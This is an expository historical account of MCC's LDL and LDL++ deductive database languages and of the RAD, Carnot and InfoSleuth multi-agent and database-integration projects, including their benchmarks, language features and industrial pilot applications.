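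LDL's requirement that rules fit into layers also excluded some sensible programs. For example, the even numbers can be defined by two rules: 0 is even, and any later number is even if the number before it is not. This definition has only one possible answer, but LDL rejected it because "even" depends on "not even", so the rules cannot be layered. LDL applied the same restriction to counts, sums and minimums, since a total is reliable only when it includes every item.

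### LDL in use

Tsur and Zaniolo first tested LDL on two applications, one that found routes on a street map with listings from the Yellow Pages and one that took orders for a warehouse. They judged the design adequate but wanted named fields, built-in inheritance and support for frames, much of which Proteus already offered. MCC had a working experimental system by the end of 1987 and completed the prototype in 1988.

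*The Deductive Database System LDL++*, by Arni, Ong and colleagues, reports that LDL was good for quickly prototyping business information systems, because its rules could serve as a specification that also ran. But trial use showed that developers also needed tools for design and graphical interfaces, which would have taken a large investment. MCC also produced pilot applications for genome research, including one for interpreting the gels used in DNA sequencing. In another kind of trial, which Tsur called "data dredging", an expert wrote a hypothesis as a set of rules and the system checked it against the data.

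The ban on sums within recursion ruled out some of the first applications the team had in mind. One was the bill of materials, which calculates a product's cost from the costs of its parts. A bicycle's cost includes the cost of its wheels, which includes the cost of their spokes, so the program has to add costs at each level. LDL could list all the parts but could not calculate their cost within the recursion.

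The system was also awkward to program. It computed the full set of answers before showing any of them, so a developer could not easily tell a slow program from one stuck in an infinite loop. It translated each program into a large C program that took a long time to compile. Ramamohanarao and Harland also noted that the system served one user at a time and kept all its tables in memory. This weakened the original reason for preferring database methods to Prolog, although later versions could connect to ordinary databases.

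In 1992 the developers of CORAL, a rival system at the University of Wisconsin, published a comparison with LDL. Both systems ran on the same type of Sun workstation.

| Task | LDL | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Simple join producing 100,000 intermediate rows | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| All ancestors in a chain of length 160, one form of the rule | 265.8 seconds | 37.4 seconds |
| The same, with the recursive rule written the other way round | 17.1 seconds | 33.5 seconds |
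| Selected ancestors in a tree, with a rule that calls itself twice | 39.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

LDL was slow on the last task because its version of magic sets handled only rules that call themselves once. CORAL's developers were testing their own system against a competitor and described the results as preliminary. But the two middle rows reflect poorly on LDL regardless of how it compares with CORAL. Both programs compute the same ancestors, yet LDL took more than 15 times as long with one form of the rule as with the other, even though it was supposed to free programmers from such concerns.

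### LDL++

MCC began work on a successor, LDL++, in 1989 and built the early versions between 1990 and 1993. The project then continued at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Zaniolo had moved, and ended with a final version in the summer of 2000.

LDL++ interpreted programs instead of translating them into C, so developers could test changes quickly. It also produced answers one at a time, as the user requested them. This was a partial return to Prolog's approach, which LDL's designers had rejected, but LDL++ could leave the processing of large tables to an outside database. A programmer could declare a table in Sybase, Oracle or DB2 and use it in rules like any other table. For a rule that finds employees who earn more than $75,000 and more than their managers, LDL++ generated a single query in SQL, the standard database language, and sent it to the database. Arni and colleagues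 said this was as efficient as writing the query directly in SQL.

The most original changes were to the language. One was the choice construct, which selects one value where several would do. In the rule

```
heir(X,Y) if ancestor(X,Y) and choice((X),(Y))
```

the choice condition allows only one Y for each X, so Ann's heir may be Bob, Cal or Dee. The program keeps a table of its choices. If it has already chosen Bob and then derives Cal, it discards Cal, much as it would discard a duplicate.

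Choice gives a meaning to some programs that stratification excludes. The rule is equivalent to one that makes Y the heir unless X already has a different heir. That version uses negation within recursion, as the rules about who chairs the meeting do. Such a program has several valid answers, and LDL++ returns any one of them. Finding a valid answer to a program with unrestricted negation is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. With choice and no other negation, finding one takes time polynomial in the size of the database. LDL++ also never has to withdraw a choice when new facts arrive, so programmers could use choice freely in recursive rules.

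Choice also lets a program count the members of a set by arranging them in a sequence, with at most one member directly after each, and then going through them in order. Stratified rules cannot determine whether a table has an odd number of rows unless they have choice or a built-in ordering. Adding choice lets them express every query that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

An ordinary count returns a single final number, which may be wrong if more items appear. LDL++ also offered a running count, which returns 1, then 2, then 3. A rule for finding people with at least two descendants can include Ann as soon as her count reaches 2, and a third descendant does not change that result. Arni and colleagues called such aggregates monotonic because new facts only add to their results.

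They gave the example of a party to which Mark, Tom and Jane are definitely coming, while others will come only if at least three of their friends do. Penny is friends with all three, so she comes. Jerry is friends with only two of them, but Penny is also his friend, so he comes too. The count of friends and the guest list therefore depend on each other. LDL would have rejected these rules, but LDL++ could run them. It could also handle the bill of materials, using a running count to check that it had the cost of every component before it passed on the cost of the whole part.

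To handle ordinary negation, LDL++ let programmers number the steps of a calculation. A rule could then apply "not" to a result from the previous step, which was already complete. Programmers could define the even numbers this way, or find the shortest route between two points. The compiler could check that a program was valid without running it, which was not possible with some competing approaches.

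### Trials in middleware and data mining

Two related MCC projects, Carnot and InfoSleuth, used LDL++ as middleware, software that connects other programs. A user could ask a question in terms of a shared ontology, and LDL++ rules translated it into queries for several databases that organised their data differently. LDL++ also converted data between formats and passed as much of the work as possible to the databases.

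A separate line of work used LDL++ for data mining, the search for unknown patterns in large collections of data. The Knowledge Miner, a 1994 prototype, combined LDL++ with programs that learn from examples, and found rules in a database about a chemical process. Other groups used LDL++ to find and correct bad records. Rules could detect records that were each plausible but contradicted one another, which checking one record at a time would miss.

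Two studies published in 1999 used LDL++ for fraud detection and for analysing what supermarket customers buy together. A mining program can produce thousands of patterns such as "people who buy pasta often buy sauce", but a manager wants to know whether a promotion changed customers' habits. The researchers used LDL++ rules to run the mining programs and to select and interpret the patterns. They wrote the mining functions as user-defined aggregates, a feature that had grown out of the choice construct. To make the mining fast enough, they had to write some of the functions in a conventional language and leave other parts to the database.

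A climate data project ran into a similar limit. LDL++ made it easy to write queries that tracked cyclones across a map over time, but there was so much data that the researchers had to move much of the search into the underlying database. In these cases LDL++ was most useful for coordinating and interpreting the work of other software.

LDL's designers intended it for expert systems that use large amounts of data, but it never found that market. Arni and colleagues considered the later trials a success, but two of them were among LDL's original designers, and they reported no commercial deployment. They blamed severe licensing restrictions and the lack of a supported product, and thought the technology's best chance was to influence other systems.

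In *Datalog and Recursive Query Processing*, Green, Huang and colleagues (2012) counted LDL++ and CORAL among the more prominent early systems, and wrote that some ideas from such prototypes had reached Oracle, DB2 and SQL Server in limited form. Datalog, the name for simple rules like the two that define ancestors, is still a research subject. The VLDB conference, where Tsur and Zaniolo presented LDL in 1986, published *Datalog with First-Class Facts* in 2025.

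## RAD and Carnot: connecting expert systems and databases

LDL++ could send queries to several databases, but companies also had expert systems that could not exchange information. Huhns and Bridgeland opened their 1990 report with a chemical plant in rural Oklahoma, where dozens of expert systems each controlled part of the processing. When a boiler failed, one system shut down production of a solvent needed to make latex paint elsewhere in the plant. The system controlling the paint did not detect this until the solvent in its pipe had dried up. Cleaning out the dried paint took six months and cost $2 million. The expert systems used the same language, hardware and network, but nobody had designed them to communicate.

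The story is best treated as an illustration, because Huhns and Bridgeland did not name the company and were writing partly to attract sponsors. Huhns told it again about two years later in *DAI in Engineering Design*, where he placed the plant in Texas. He added that each expert system had only 10 to 100 rules and that the plant's engineers had written them within a few months. One large system for the whole plant would have taken years to build, and the engineers could not have maintained it. That is a good reason to connect small systems, whether or not the accident happened as described.

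Michael Huhns had worked on related problems before. *All Publications and Presentations* (Huhns, 2025) lists papers from 1985 and 1986 on MINDS, a system for finding documents spread across the computers in an office, and a 1988 paper on Argo, which designed things by analogy. Huhns also edited two early books on distributed artificial intelligence, the study of how separate programs can solve problems together.

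### RAD

RAD, which MCC built on top of Proteus, was a shell for expert systems that work together. Each expert system became an agent, a program that reasons from its own knowledge and exchanges messages with other programs or people. Agents registered with a name server, which kept a directory of their addresses, so they could join or leave at any time. They sent each other queries to request information and assertions to supply it. In the paint plant, the solvent agent could have sent an assertion that production had stopped.

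RAD's agents allocated tasks using the Contract Net, a method Reid Smith published in 1980 that imitates how businesses hire contractors. Suppose a customer reports that a computer has crashed. The agent that takes the report acts as manager and announces the task, with a description, the abilities required and a deadline for bids. Agents that specialise in disks or power supplies compare the task with their abilities and other work, and some of them bid. The manager awards the task to one bidder, which does the work and reports back. Any agent can act as manager, so the winner can announce part of the job as a new task. If the winner fails, the original manager can look for another agent. But the manager can choose only among the agents that bid, and the best one may be busy.

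Expert systems that divide up a problem sometimes need one another's conclusions to solve it. Huhns and Bridgeland described a manufacturer with separate expert systems for diagnosing each part of an oscilloscope. When a capacitor in the power supply failed, it also destroyed a diode in the waveform generator. None of the expert systems could explain the fault on its own, because each covered only one part.

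Huhns and Bridgeland called RAD the first general-purpose platform for building multi-agent systems. They wrote that existing expert systems in other languages could communicate through it without being rewritten, but later in the same report they listed the protocols for OPS5 and Cyc's language as future work. In a later paper, Huhns included OPS5 systems among those RAD could connect.

### How agents shared beliefs

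An agent that relies on another agent's conclusion needs to know when the other agent withdraws it. RAD therefore extended the truth maintenance in Proteus to work across several agents. Each agent gave every belief one of three labels:

- *Internal*: the agent has a valid justification of its own.
- *External*: the agent believes it because another agent asserted it.
- *Out*: the agent does not believe it.

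At least one of the agents that share a belief must hold it internally. Otherwise two agents could each go on believing something only because the other did.

Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, gave the example of a patient's agent that asks a friend's agent to recommend a dentist. The friend's agent believes that a dentist called Dennis is reputable, infers that he is qualified, and recommends him. The recommendation is internal to the friend's agent and external to the patient's agent, which uses it to justify scheduling an appointment. If the friend's agent stops believing that Dennis is reputable, it drops the recommendation, and the patient's agent then drops its copy and the plan to schedule the appointment. The patient's agent can do this without knowing why the friend's agent recommended him.

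Other changes are harder to handle. When an agent adds or removes a justification, the algorithm erases the labels of the beliefs that might be affected and looks for a consistent new set. To involve as few agents and change as few beliefs as possible, it starts with the agent's private beliefs and includes more only if it has to.

In an invented version of the paint plant, the paint agent can get solvent from a pipeline or a storage tank. It plans to use either one as long as it does not plan to use the other, and at first it plans to use the pipeline. Planning to use an empty pipeline counts as a contradiction. The paint agent and the solvent agent share the belief that the pipeline has solvent, which the solvent agent infers because it is producing some. Then the boiler fails.

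| Attempt | Beliefs the agents reconsider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The solvent agent's private beliefs that the boiler is running and that it is producing solvent | Fails. Both beliefs go out, which leaves neither agent with its own reason to believe that the pipeline has solvent |
| 2 | The same, plus the shared belief about the pipeline and whatever follows from it | Fails. The shared belief goes out, but the paint agent still plans to use the pipeline |
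| 3 | The same, plus the paint agent's choice between the pipeline and the tank | Succeeds. The paint agent plans to use the tank |

The third attempt reconsiders a belief that led to the contradiction, whereas the second followed only the consequences of the change. Within one attempt, the shared beliefs may also be labeled in several ways. If an agent cannot fit its private beliefs to one labeling, the algorithm backtracks and tries another. If the plant had no tank, the algorithm would eventually run out of beliefs to reconsider and report that the agents' beliefs were inconsistent.

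Huhns and Bridgeland (1991) stated in *Multiagent truth maintenance* that the algorithm guarantees consistency within each agent and on the data that agents share. They also called it complete, meaning that it will either find a consistent state, if one exists, or report failure. Read literally, this definition would allow the algorithm to miss a consistent state that exists. Huhns elsewhere gave the stronger and more usual definition, which requires an algorithm to find a consistent state whenever one exists.

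Agents could still disagree about anything they had not shared. When such a disagreement arose during a task, they were supposed to negotiate by exchanging their justifications. RAD did not decide what the agents should share, so it would have saved the paint only if someone had thought to share the state of the pipeline. Huhns and Bridgeland acknowledged that RAD made cooperation possible but did not guarantee that it would succeed or be efficient.

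Singh pointed out that the method assumes cooperative agents that represent their knowledge the same way. It also cannot undo actions. The patient's agent can drop its plan to see Dennis, but truth maintenance alone will not cancel an appointment the agent has already made.

Another problem is that two agents may use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things, and so can disagree without either detecting it. Carnot was MCC's attempt to solve this for databases as well as expert systems.

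### Carnot's common ontology

Carnot began in 1990, according to *Carnot Prototype* by Woelk, Cannata and colleagues. It aimed to let people use a company's many incompatible databases as if they were one. Huhns worked on the project, and RAD's agents became one of its components.

Two approaches to combining databases were common. One merged their schemas, which describe how each database organises its data, into a single global schema. This was convenient for users, but someone had to build a new global schema whenever a database changed, and existing programs might stop working. The other left the databases separate and gave users tools for combining the parts they needed. This was easier to maintain, but users had to understand every database they wanted to query.

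Carnot kept the databases separate and mapped each one to a common ontology from Cyc. Ten databases need 10 mappings, while linking each pair directly would take 45 links. Adding an eleventh database takes one more mapping and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Woelk and colleagues chose Cyc because it already covered many of the subjects of company databases. It also described the different kinds of database, which helped in translating between them.

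Each mapping consisted of articulation axioms, which state that an expression in one vocabulary is equivalent to an expression in another. Huhns, Singh and Ksiezyk, in *Global Information Management via Local Autonomous Agents*, used the example of a program that asks about automobiles when one database calls them "Car" and another calls them "Auto". In their notation, the axioms for the two databases would be

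ist(Cyc, Automobile(x)) ⇔ ist(DB1, Car(x))

ist(Cyc, Automobile(x)) ⇔ ist(DB2, Auto(x))

where "ist" means "is true in the context". Something is an automobile in Cyc's terms exactly when it is a Car in the first database's terms, and likewise for an Auto in the second.

The query goes through the following steps:

1. A program called a mediator uses the axioms for the user's application to translate the query into Cyc's vocabulary.
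2. Other mediators use the databases' axioms to turn it into one query about Car and another about Auto.
3. They translate each query into the language its database uses, such as SQL.
4. Carnot sends the queries to the databases, which can process them at the same time.
5. It translates the answers back into the user's terms and combines them.

The user never has to learn either database's vocabulary. Sometimes the values need translating too. In *Information Management for Cooperative Engineering*, Huhns and Singh imagined an engineer comparing two rivet suppliers, one of which lists the price of a single rivet and the other the price of a hundred.

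A graphical tool called MIST displayed a database's schema next to Cyc, helped the user find matching concepts, and then generated the axioms. The user still had to decide whether "Car" in a particular database meant the same as Cyc's "Automobile" or, say, only the cars the company owned. If Cyc lacked a suitable concept, the user had to add one.

### Searching Eastman Chemical's old experiments

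In *The Carnot Heterogeneous Database Project*, Singh, Cannata and colleagues described four applications they had built with sponsors. One was at Eastman Chemical, whose databases held information going back 35 years. The research database had about 100 tables of experimental results. A query could take days or weeks and often required help from an expert. Chemists who could not find an old result had to repeat the experiment, which could cost several thousand dollars.

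Carnot gave the chemists a form, which used LDL++, and an English interface, which used KBNL. A chemist could type "Find polymers with elongation of 3.3 and creep of 4.4". The database recorded more than one kind of each property, so KBNL prompted the chemist to specify which ones, such as elongation at break in the chemical resistance tests and adhesive creep at time 50. KBNL then generated an SQL query with readable names such as ADHESIVE_CREEP. Carnot used its axioms to replace these names with the database's real ones, such as TB_ADH_CREP, and ran the query.

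The axioms that Singh and colleagues published for this application used a shared vocabulary made for Eastman and did not mention Cyc. They explained that many of the concepts in the tables were obscure to them, so they first worked out a shared description of the database. Cyc's common-sense knowledge was probably little help with kinds of adhesive creep. The approach of using a common vocabulary still worked, but the team had to create it as well as the mappings.

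The system was in operation when they wrote, and they were still improving it. They did not report how much faster queries had become or how many repeated experiments the system had prevented.

### Automating orders for telephone lines

Carnot's most ambitious use of agents was at Ameritech, a regional telephone company. Singh and Huhns report in *Automating Workflows for Service Provisioning* that setting up one type of digital line took more than two weeks and involved 48 operations on 16 databases. People did 23 of the operations by hand. The goal was to cut this to less than two hours while keeping the old systems, because many other programs depended on them.

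Four agents handled each order. An interface agent helped a person fill in the form and checked it for mistakes. A scheduling agent planned the tasks so that as many as possible ran at the same time, and a processing agent carried them out on the databases. If a task failed, a repair agent advised the scheduling agent on what to do. Three of the four were RAD expert systems. They sometimes used different terms for the same thing, such as "Transaction" and "DB-Transaction", so their mediators translated their messages through Cyc's vocabulary.

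A database normally makes either every change in a transaction or none. Guaranteeing this was impractical across 16 separate systems, many of which provided too little information about their operations. Carnot let each task finish on its own and corrected the results if a later task failed. For example, if the company could not assign a circuit to the customer, the agents cancelled the order and reversed any bill. If only the billing failed, they continued with the order and retried the billing later.

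Truth maintenance made this easier to program. The justification for billing a customer included the assumption that nobody had cancelled the order. If the circuit assignment failed, that assumption no longer held and the scheduling agent stopped trying to bill. If the agent had already sent the bill, it gained a justification for cancelling the bill. The agents could therefore handle billing that succeeded on the fifth attempt and a circuit assignment that then failed, although no programmer had written instructions for that sequence. This partly dealt with the limitation Singh later described. Truth maintenance cannot undo an action, but it can prompt an agent to take another action that compensates for it.

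The system was a proof of concept, and the two-hour figure was a target rather than a measured result. Singh and Huhns reported that a new version was being prepared for one switching centre, with wider use to follow if it succeeded. It would reuse some of their ideas but not their LISP-based system. They thought AI had been most useful for building a prototype quickly and handling errors, and that in practice AI might have to take a "more mundane" form than its inventors had envisioned. Much of the work had little to do with AI. For example, finding out how orders moved through the company took several person-months, mostly by Ameritech staff.

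### Other applications and attempts to sell Carnot

At Bellcore, the research company owned by the regional telephone companies, Carnot used LDL++ rules to look for errors in records of cables and equipment. One rule required each cable to link to only one loop, the line that runs to a customer. Other rules identified records that were suspicious but not necessarily wrong, so a person had to confirm each error before the program corrected it.

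For the US Department of Defense, Carnot combined a text search program with ordinary databases. An analyst could search for reports about the MiG-29, a Soviet fighter plane, and get web pages in which the plane's name linked to its price or top speed from a database. To make this possible, expert users had mapped the search terms and the database tables to the same ontology. Other analysts could then reuse the mappings without knowing how the databases worked.

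Singh and colleagues, who built the system, acknowledged that all four applications were still prototypes and would need much more work to reach commercial quality. The same staff had developed the technology and installed it at the companies, which avoided some of the delay that had troubled MCC's earlier projects. Even so, a project needed someone inside the company willing to commit people and equipment. Most companies would have preferred a finished product, but several serious attempts to turn Carnot into one failed, for what Singh and colleagues described only as business reasons. The sponsors nevertheless gave Carnot some of the best technical reviews of any MCC project.

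### InfoSleuth

Carnot relied on someone who knew which databases existed and could map each of them to the ontology. This was reasonable inside one company but not on the internet, where new sources appeared constantly and nobody was in charge of registering them. InfoSleuth, Carnot's successor, was meant for the internet. Woelk and Tomlinson set out the plan in *The InfoSleuth Project* while MCC was still looking for sponsors, and expected InfoSleuth to become a separate project in January 1995.

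The owner of a database would advertise its contents using a shared set of categories, and software would help write the description. Agents would search these advertisements for relevant sources, query them and combine the results. They could also keep watching for new sources. In one of Woelk and Tomlinson's examples, a marketing manager asks an agent where to test a new product. That agent consults another that specialises in real estate, which can identify which databases to use and charges a fee. The databases' owners also receive payment.
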